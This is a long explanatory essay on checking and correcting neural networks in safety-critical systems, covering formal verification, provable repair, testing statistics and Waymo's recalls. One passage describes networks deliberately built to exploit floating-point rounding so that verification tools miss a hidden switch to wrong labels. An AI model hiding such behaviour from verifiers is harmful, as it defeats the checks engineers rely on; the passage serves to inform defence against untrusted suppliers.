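A regression test can also miss a loss of robustness. The model in the first example still labels hostile aircraft B correctly, but B's score has fallen from 0.2 to 0.065, so a smaller disturbance to the input would now make the model label B as friendly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats this as a separate kind of regression because it does not show up in accuracy figures. Engineers can look for it by disturbing the test inputs, but they have to choose which disturbances to try.

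Even if every label stays correct, an update can cause a failure elsewhere in the system. Suppose the tracking software ignores any label with a confidence below 90%. If the new model labels a hostile aircraft correctly but with 85% confidence instead of the old model's 95%, the software will drop the aircraft. Tests of the model alone will not catch this, so engineers have to retest the whole system after each correction.

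## Can anyone guarantee that a fix works every time?

Engineers can sometimes prove that a corrected network behaves as required for every input in a stated set. They can do this for small networks, and for some large ones if the set is narrow. Otherwise they rely on tests, which can show that a failure has become rarer but not that it will never happen again. Neither method requires understanding the network's weights, but tests are much stronger evidence if engineers know what caused the failure.

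### Proving a rule for every input

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for all inputs in a stated set. Researchers often test verification methods for neural networks on ACAS Xu, which tells an uncrewed aircraft how to avoid colliding with another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds and stored it in a table, but the table is too big for an aircraft's computer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a heavily reduced version takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to imitate the table.

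Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined 45 prototypes of these networks. Each network takes in five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and advises either carrying on or turning weakly or strongly to the left or right. They proved, for example, that a network will always advise carrying on if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

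Such proofs are difficult because a network's units can be on or off in so many combinations. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero if it is not (the unit is off). If engineers know which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check over a range of inputs. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there could be as many as 2³⁰⁰ formulas to check, a number with 91 digits.

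A tiny network shows how a proof can work. It has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1. One unit computes max(0, *x*), another computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

1. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output cannot exceed 2. This is true but not good enough.
2. The engineer splits the problem in two. If *x* is zero or more, the second unit is off and the output is *x*.
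3. If *x* is negative, the first unit is off and the output is −*x*.
4. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the proof is complete.

The engineer never had to try a particular value of *x*, or explain why training produced these two units.

Splitting all 300 units this way would take far too long. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, first lets some units break the on-or-off rule. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only if it has to. The researchers found that it could ignore many units altogether. Earlier specialised tools had managed only 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of units.

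### How large a network can a proof cover?

Researchers have compared their verification tools in a yearly competition since 2020. One set of 186 questions covers whether ten properties hold for the ACAS Xu networks, with some properties checked on all 45 networks. When researchers first tried these questions, the answers took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now answer all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds for each question.

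The property held in 139 cases. In the other 47, the tools found a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property. Engineers can use these counterexamples to correct failures before anyone flies the aircraft.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of the other networks:

| Network's task | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
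| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classifying small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying small photographs (conventional image networks) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
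| Classifying large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGG16 is by far the largest of these networks, and the tool proved every property. The vision transformers, which are built like language models, are about 2,000 times smaller, but their calculations are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but these proofs need confirmation. The competition counts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the people who set these questions had already removed most of the images with known counterexamples.

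*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) says that formal verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand units. The VGG16 result shows that this is too pessimistic for some narrow questions, but the ones about images are very narrow. A typical one is whether the label stays the same if every pixel becomes brighter or darker by up to 1/255 of the full range, a difference nobody would notice. If engineers had corrected a network that mistook a friendly aircraft for a hostile one, a proof like this would cover the recorded image and near-copies of it, but not the same aircraft seen from another angle on the next flight.

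Wider guarantees tend to come with lower accuracy. One competition benchmark uses networks that researchers trained to make proofs easier. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the winning tool could prove that the network would stay correct under such changes for 66.0% of the images. For a network of the same design trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

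### Repairs that come with a proof

A verification tool can show that a network breaks a rule, but not how to change the weights. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a method that finds a correction and guarantees it at the same time.

Suppose the last layer of an air-defence network multiplies two internal values by the weights 1 and −1 and adds the results to get a score. The network labels an aircraft hostile if the score is above 0. A friendly aircraft with the internal values 2 and 1 scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the network wrongly labels it hostile. A hostile aircraft with the values 4 and 1 scores 3. An engineer wants the friendly aircraft to score 0 or less and the hostile one to still score at least 2.

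If the two weights change by *a* and *b*, the requirements are:

- 2(1 + *a*) + (−1 + *b*) ≤ 0, which simplifies to 2*a* + *b* ≤ −1
- 4(1 + *a*) + (−1 + *b*) ≥ 2, which simplifies to 4*a* + *b* ≥ −1

Together these mean that *a* cannot be negative. If *a* is 0, *b* has to be −1, and if *a* is larger, *b* has to change by more than 1. The smallest total change therefore leaves the first weight at 1 and makes the second −2, which gives the two aircraft scores of 0 and 2.

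Without the second requirement, the smallest change would have been to cut the first weight to 0.5. That would also have corrected the friendly aircraft, but the hostile aircraft's score would have dropped to 1.

Computers can solve much larger problems of this kind by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. The method also shows when no change to the chosen layer would work. If engineers retrain the network instead and the retraining fails, they can't tell whether another learning rate would have succeeded.

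The guarantee covers only the cases in the constraints:

| Aircraft | Internal values | Score before | Score after | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, in the constraints | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | Friendly (corrected) |
| Hostile, in the constraints | 4, 1 | 3 | 2 | Hostile |
| Friendly, not in the constraints | 1, 3 | −2 | −5 | Friendly |
| Hostile, not in the constraints | 3, 2 | 1 | −1 | Friendly (new error) |

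The third aircraft's score moves further than either score the engineer constrained, although its label stays correct. The fix causes a regression on the fourth aircraft. The method finds the smallest change to the weights, which may not be the smallest change to the network's decisions.

The example is simple because no units come after the last layer. Changing a weight in an earlier layer may switch units in later layers on or off, so the score no longer changes in a straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this by using two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on. The second copy uses the same on-or-off pattern but has its own weights, and the engineer changes only these. With the pattern fixed, the score is linear in the weights of any one layer, so linear programming works again. The repaired network has to run both copies, which takes more computation.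 *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, published in 2023 by Thakur and other researchers, presents a successor method that keeps the network's original structure.

The method can also correct infinitely many inputs at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a network that reads handwritten digits, whose accuracy fell from 96.5% to 20% when researchers added fog to the images. An engineer might want the network to read a digit correctly with any amount of fog, from none to full. As the fog thickens, units in the network switch on or off at certain points. These points divide the range of fog into stretches, and within each stretch, each digit's score changes in a straight line. If the right digit scores highest at both ends of a stretch, it also scores highest everywhere between them, so the engineer needs constraints only at the ends.

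This method is practical for lines, and for flat two-dimensional areas in medium-sized networks. A rule for ACAS Xu usually covers a region with five dimensions, one for each input, so the method may only let engineers repair slices of that region, even though they can check whether a network obeys the rule everywhere. They would then have to run a verification tool on the repaired network to find out whether the rest of the region was safe.

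### Where a proof stops

Engineers can only prove a property that they can write down precisely. This is fairly easy for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. The original table also lists the right advice for each point on a grid, so engineers can check a network against it. They can then store the right answer wherever the network is wrong, as Christensen and colleagues do for simplified versions of the system. But nobody has a formula that picks out every possible camera image of a friendly aircraft.

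One way round this is to train a second network to generate images from a few numbers. In the competition, one set of questions was about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera. Researchers connected it to an image generator, so the inputs to the combined network were the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. Several tools answered all 60 questions. However, the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they leave out a wet runway with reflections if the generator never produces one.

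A rule about individual decisions may also fail to keep an aircraft safe over a whole flight, because each piece of advice changes where the aircraft will be when it needs the next one. The European Space Agency project *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) addresses this problem for spacecraft. Its researchers combine the network with the equations of motion and calculate limits on the resulting paths, such as how close two objects could come.

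The verification tool itself can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Most of the 1,135 errors came from a single tool with a last-minute bug. Vibecheck, which finished second, had no errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check, which would reduce engineers' need to trust the tool.

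Most proofs assume that the network uses exact arithmetic, but real computers round. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit the difference. They added a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to a network that classifies handwritten digits. The exact answer is 1, but rounding in 32-bit arithmetic makes it 0. They connected the unit so that its value determined whether the network behaved normally or gave wrong labels. The network was right on 98.11% of test images at one level of precision and on 0.11% at the other. All ten configurations of verification tools they tried missed the problem.

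The output of other networks depended on the order in which the computer added numbers. On one graphics chip, a network was right 0.11% of the time when it processed images one by one and 98.11% of the time when it processed them in batches of ten. The tools caught that network, but six of the ten configurations missed a harder version that also went wrong on real hardware.

Nobody is likely to build such a network by accident. Engineers can allow for rounding in an ordinary network by proving a slightly stricter rule. For instance, if they know the rounding error is never more than 0.001, they can prove that a friendly aircraft's exact score is always below −0.001. The attacks are more worrying if a network comes from a supplier that the engineers don't trust.

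Repeatability helps guarantee a network's behaviour. Szász and colleagues explain that a tool can give a valid guarantee for the running network if the computer always performs the operations in the same order, and the tool follows that order and the computer's rounding rules exactly. If the order can vary, the tool has to cover every possible order, which they suspect is computationally intractable in general. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a limited rounding error, as a promising alternative.

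### How many clean tests show that a fix worked?

When engineers can't prove that a failure has gone, they have to test for it. Suppose an air-defence model mislabels a friendly aircraft in one encounter out of 1,000. Engineers retrain it, test it on 500 new encounters and see no failures. This is very weak evidence that the fix worked, because even if the retraining did nothing, the chance of a clean result is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%.

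To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need enough clean tests, *n*, to make

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need roughly 3 divided by *p* tests without a failure. If the true rate were *p* or higher, they would see a result this good no more than 5% of the time. They need 2,995 clean tests to show that the rate is now below the original 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If one test fails, the number needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,400.

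Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a useless fix will pass by chance. Suppose engineers try ten fixes that do nothing and run 2,995 new tests after each. Each fix has a 5% chance of passing them all, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Engineers should therefore require more evidence for the tenth fix than for the first.

These calculations are valid only if the tests are independent and resemble the encounters the system will face. A video of one aircraft may contain 3,000 images, but if the model gets the first image right, it will probably get the next one right too, so the video is closer to one test than to 3,000 independent tests.

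Random tests also leave gaps. ESA points out that even a very large set of simulations checks only separate points, and that a network may fail at an input between them. A tiny gap that hardly any flight passes through adds almost nothing to the failure rate, so it matters much less to engineers who only want to estimate that rate than to those who must protect the system from an attacker looking for the gap.

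### One failure in a billion hours

The most critical aircraft systems must meet a far stricter target. Levy and Perl give the example of flight control, where the permitted failure rate is one per billion hours. To show this by testing, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many hours. If the engineers changed the software in the meantime, they might have to start again.

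Two papers made this point about conventional software in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical methods could not establish such low failure rates because they would require a prohibitive amount of testing. They found the same problem with models that predict reliability from how quickly failures become rarer during debugging.

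Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record tells someone who knows nothing else about a system. Under their assumptions, if the system has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. Its chance of failing in the next hour is about 1 in 1,000, a million times the target for flight control. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice. They thought that combining several kinds of evidence would support stronger claims, but not strong enough to show that a system meets such a target.

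Simulation could shorten the testing, but the result would be only as good as the simulator. If 1,000 computers each ran 100 times faster than real time, they could get through 3 billion hours in under four years. But if the simulator omitted a dangerous condition that occurs once in 10 million hours, the real failure rate could be 100 times the target even if the test found no failures.

Levy and Perl propose a statistical method for estimating how often random disturbances to an input would make a network give a wrong answer. The method disturbs the input many times, records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to these figures. The curve gives an estimate of the error rate even if no errors occurred during the tests. On small ACAS Xu networks, the results were within 1% of the exact values, and the calculation took less than 16 minutes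 instead of hours.

For very rare failures, though, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, far beyond anything a few thousand tests would produce. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the figures do not always follow a bell curve, even after a mathematical adjustment. The method also covers only disturbances that engineers have chosen, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the system will meet a situation they did not think of.

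Conventional flight software has never passed a 3-billion-hour test either. Authorities accept it largely because of the traceability that DO-178C requires. Much of that evidence does not exist for a learned model, so the case for its safety depends more on testing.

### What a known cause adds

Knowing the cause can reduce the number of tests enormously. Suppose the air-defence model fails in one encounter out of 1,000 because of one radar's background noise. That radar is involved in 1% of encounters, and the model fails in 10% of those. Engineers who know this can run all their tests on recordings from the noisy radar:

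| Claim (95% confidence) | Clean tests on random encounters | Clean tests on the noisy radar |
|---|---|---|
| The fix has reduced the failure rate | 2,995 | 29 |
| This failure now occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters | 29,956 | 299 |

The second row works because the noisy radar is involved in 1% of encounters, so a failure rate below 1% on those encounters adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate.

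The reduction in testing depends on the explanation being right. If the noise caused only half the failures, the model would pass all 299 tests and still fail in one encounter out of 2,000. Engineers can check the explanation against the failures they have already recorded. Suppose there were 20, and all of them involved the noisy radar. Up to 14% of such failures could still have another cause (with 95% confidence). If 14% did, the model would fail for that other reason in about one encounter out of 7,000. The engineers could therefore support a claim that the model fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, but not fewer than one in 10,000. For the stronger claim, they would need more recorded failures, a direct experiment such as removing the noise from the failed recordings, or more tests on other radars.

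This makes explanation useful even when engineers repair the model by ordinary retraining. They need to know which conditions produce the failure and how often those conditions occur in service, but they do not have to trace the failure to particular weights.

Targeted tests do not reveal regressions on other radars, however, because all 299 recordings come from the noisy one.

### Does evidence from before the change still count?

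Suppose the old model handled a million encounters in service, and its only failures involved the noisy radar. How the engineers made the fix determines whether they can still use this record as evidence that other failures are rare.

If they used the new model only for the noisy radar and kept the old model for every other radar, the record still counts in full for the other radars. If they retrained the whole model, the record belongs to a model no longer in use, and the cautious response is to ignore it and start a new record.

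They can recover some of its value by replaying old recordings through both models. The new model can fail only in cases where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

If the models agree on 29,956 randomly chosen recordings from the other radars, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on fewer than 1 in 10,000. The new model's failure rate on those radars is then at most 1 in 10,000 higher than the old one's. If the engineers replay a million recordings and find no disagreement, the limit falls to about 3 in a million. Nobody has to label the recordings, because the engineers are only comparing the two models.

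But retrained models rarely agree so closely. The two image networks that Yan and colleagues compared disagreed on about a tenth of the test images. At that level of disagreement, engineers can infer almost nothing about the new model from the old one's record. Training the new model to imitate the old one should help, but engineers then need to compare the two on recordings not used for training, or they will overestimate the agreement.

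Replaying recordings also works better for some systems than others. A radar classifier can change its label without changing the recording of the aircraft, but if a collision-avoidance network gives different advice, the aircraft will fly somewhere else, and the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Engineers then need a simulator or new flights.

A proof that the old and new models agree everywhere outside the corrected cases would preserve all of the earlier evidence about those other cases. The standard format for specifying problems for verification tools could not describe properties of two networks together until a new version in 2026. Engineers can now use it to request such a proof, but they still have to state exactly where the models should agree, and the networks have to be simple enough for the tools to handle.

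## What happened when Waymo fixed its driving software?

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, tried to correct three kinds of dangerous driving. It identified causes for two and changed the software, but similar incidents followed both updates. For the third, driving into floodwater, it restricted where and when its cars could go, and it does not appear to have announced a permanent fix.

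Companies that recall vehicle software in the US must describe the defect and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, which publishes the filings. Waymo's filings do not identify which parts of its automated driving system are learned models. Driverless cars commonly use learned models to recognise objects and predict what other road users will do, and Waymo traced some of its cars' errors to those tasks.

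### Why the cars drove past school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the bus's side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so similar incidents had probably happened already.

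According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), two features of the software combined to cause this behaviour. One keeps the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo changed how the software makes these predictions in a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the cars in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to get out of the way.

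The first feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem, so this was a regression. A test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed it.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in cars passing school buses. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction as a "hotfix" instead of waiting for the next regular update. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first incident it knew of. The company filed the recall on 10 December, after finishing the repair.

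The explanation was useful because it showed Waymo something it could change. With the hotfix, a car no longer treats getting out of a school bus's way as more important than staying still for it. As Waymo describes it, the hotfix stops the car from acting on the mistaken judgement that it is blocking the bus, but does not correct that judgement. Waymo could instead have gone back to the software it used before August, as Airbus did with the A320, but it would have lost the newer release's other changes.

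### Violations during and after the update

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed its stopped school buses. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

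TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer, who complained that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo said in a 5 November letter that software updates were in place. But Waymo only began installing the hotfix that day, so the five cars may not have had it yet. These incidents are therefore not evidence that the hotfix failed, though the district had good reason to object to the letter.

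Later incidents are harder to explain away. An email from NHTSA's Tanya Topka, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, shows that the district had counted all 19 by 24 November. At least three more followed:

| Date | Incident | Did the car have the hotfix? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 November 2025 | 14 of the district's 19 | No |
| 5 to 24 November | The other five | Possibly |
| 19 December | A car slowed down, apparently without stopping, as an adult and a child crossed in front of it | Yes |
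| 12 January 2026 | A car stopped, then passed a bus that was picking up students | Yes |
| 14 January | A car passed a bus on a special-needs route | Yes |

The last column relies on Waymo's statement that it had updated every affected car by 17 November. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* describes the December video and reports a district total of at least 22. Children were visible in seven of the recordings.

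Some of the earlier incidents may also have had a different cause. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour it described in the recall, although Austin had counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta had counted another six. A violation caught on camera does not always lead to a citation, so people outside the company cannot tell from these figures whether Waymo's explanation covers every case.

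### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The incident on 12 January had a cause that the hotfix could not have removed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructed it in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

1. A Waymo car with nobody in it came towards a stopped school bus on a road with no central divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.
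2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
5. The remote worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and a human driver behind it did the same.

The hotfix may well have worked here. The car stopped, then moved off after someone gave it a wrong answer. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it moved because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus.

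School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the NTSB's account, which is preliminary and leaves the probable cause open. "Human error" would also be an incomplete explanation. The car's software could not confidently determine whether the bus's signals were active, even in daylight and clear weather, and it allowed the car to pass the bus on the basis of one wrong answer from a remote worker. Waymo could therefore train its remote workers better, improve how its cars recognise the signals, or require stronger evidence before a car drives on.

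Investigators still have to find out why the worker answered "No". If the video was too poor to show the lights, more training would not help much. Waymo and the school district have been recording buses' lights in different patterns and conditions, which suggests Waymo thinks recognition may be part of the problem.

Investigators identified the wrong answer from a record of the car's query and the response it received, without examining the model's weights. But the record does not show why the driving software was uncertain.

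### Did the school-bus fix fail?

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the hotfix, though there is no public evidence that it failed to remove the cause Waymo had found. When a failure has several causes, a correction can work every time for one of them while the others still produce the failure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Waymo's cars wrongly pass ten of every 1,000 stopped school buses they meet. Six violations happen because the software classifies the car as blocking the bus, three because it misreads the bus's lights, and one because a remote worker gives a wrong answer. Fixing the first cause completely would still leave four violations per 1,000 buses.

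In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA found happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has closed its original investigation, and the total number of incidents is redacted in the public version of its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

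The fact that "most" violations came after the hotfix may be less serious than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas NHTSA kept its first investigation open for almost a year after the hotfix. In the invented example, if the cars met 1,000 stopped buses a month, there would be 20 violations in the two months before the correction and 24 in the six months after it, even though the correction had reduced the rate by 60%. Without the total number of violations, their dates and the number of stopped buses the cars met, outsiders cannot work out how much the hotfix helped.

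Waymo told Reuters that its cars had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and not every violation leads to a citation. Waymo said the first incident it linked to the recall did not.

### What NHTSA wanted Waymo to explain

NHTSA has asked Waymo for explanations as well as results. In a letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked for the causes of each incident and a brief explanation of the decisions that led to it. It also asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. If these did not make the car's behaviour "fully interpretable", Waymo was to add views of what the system had perceived and how it had planned.

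Such an explanation would let an engineer see whether the car failed to detect the stop arm, or detected it and drove on anyway. NHTSA did not ask which weights were responsible. Its request is practical because the system produces predictions and plans that people can display. It would be harder to answer if a single network turned camera images directly into steering and braking.

The letter also asked about the role of remote workers and the criteria they used to decide whether a car could proceed. NHTSA sent it nearly six weeks before a remote worker gave the wrong answer in Austin, so the regulator had already recognised that these workers' decisions could matter.

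### Slowing down for a flood without stopping

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

The car had detected the water, so a failure to detect it does not explain what happened. But this does not show why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it, and Waymo left the form's cause field blank. The decision may be difficult to correct, because a car that stopped for every patch of water on a fast road could be hit from behind. The software has to distinguish dangerous water from harmless water.

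Waymo temporarily narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are approved to operate. On the day of the incident, it changed their maps and added weather-related limits to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Engineers can make such changes within hours and without knowing why the software made its choice, but the restrictions work only if engineers can predict where roads will flood.

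The fix did not keep every car out of floods. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These may have been slower streets that the April restriction did not cover.

NHTSA did not accept the restriction as a complete remedy. On 11 May, it marked the remedy as "not supplied" in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and told Waymo to file an amended report describing one. Waymo had said it was developing a final remedy.

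### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo made more progress with construction zones, but its cars drove into closed lanes again within months. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes.

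When Waymo first filed a recall for 3,871 vehicles on 17 June, it promised software improvements in general terms. It gave more detail on 2 July in an amended version, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The changes match the causes it had found:

| Problem | Change to the software |
|---|---|
| The car did not recognise the construction zone | Better recognition |
| The car put avoiding other freeway hazards first | More weight on construction zones |
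| The car kept driving at speed once inside | Slower driving if the car detects that it may be in a construction zone |

Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a closed lane. This last change is sensible because it can reduce the danger even if the first two fail. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

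Waymo's account of the causes was less precise than the one it gave for school buses. It attributed the Bay Area incidents to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the roadworks. The two causes need different corrections, and the filing does not show which applied to which car.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, which gives no sign that the June update had solved the problem. The comparison is rough, because Waymo may have had more cars on freeways by the autumn, it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the later count may include closures without roadworks.

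The incidents often came in groups. Five happened in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three near Burlingame, California, on 5 November, when cars entered the same closure. Engineers would expect this from a systematic fault, because every car has the same software.

On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV said the latest incidents had happened despite the corrective actions Waymo took after May. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continued testing with people behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

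Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy. It is not clear whether the June update failed to remove the causes Waymo had named or whether the cars entered closed lanes for a new reason.

The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations before it lifts its ban. Waymo could in principle provide this through testing, without explaining the earlier errors. But in June it had explanations and a software update that matched them, and they were not enough.

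Waymo filed another recall on the same day, after a collision involving a police officer who was directing traffic. The car had correctly stopped for the officer but moved again when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, much as other Waymo cars had stopped for school buses and then moved. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

In several of these cases, the cars detected what mattered but gave it too little weight. They prioritized clearing the way for a bus over waiting for it, and avoiding other hazards over staying out of roadworks. Waymo can correct each conflict it knows about, but there may be many more. If the software had to balance 20 such considerations, 190 pairs could conflict, and explaining one error would usually reveal only one of them.

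### Waymo's overall safety record

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It also told The Independent that its cars injure pedestrians in one-twelfth as many crashes. Even if these figures are accurate, they may reveal little about whether a particular fix worked, because crash statistics don't include a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo reported no collisions in either the school-bus recall or the November recall for closed lanes.

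NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

The Austin district has reported thousands of school bus passing violations in a school year, most of them by human drivers. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo looked at how often people pass school buses, but it did not include the rates in its filing. Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals do not show which is more likely to pass a given bus. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each of its cars has encountered a stopped school bus, which would make it possible to calculate Waymo's rate.

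## Can safeguards around the model make up for what cannot be fixed inside it?

Engineers can leave a fault in a learned model and still prevent the accident it would cause, as long as a simpler system can recognise the danger and has a safe way to respond. This works well for limits such as a minimum altitude, which an ordinary instrument can measure. It works much less well when recognising the danger requires another learned model, as it often does on a city street.

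### Trusting the model as little as possible

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that high confidence in a critical component requires understanding how it works inside, because testing alone would take too long. Engineers do not understand learned models well enough for this, so the paper recommends relying on the models as little as possible and surrounding them with layers of simpler systems that engineers do understand.

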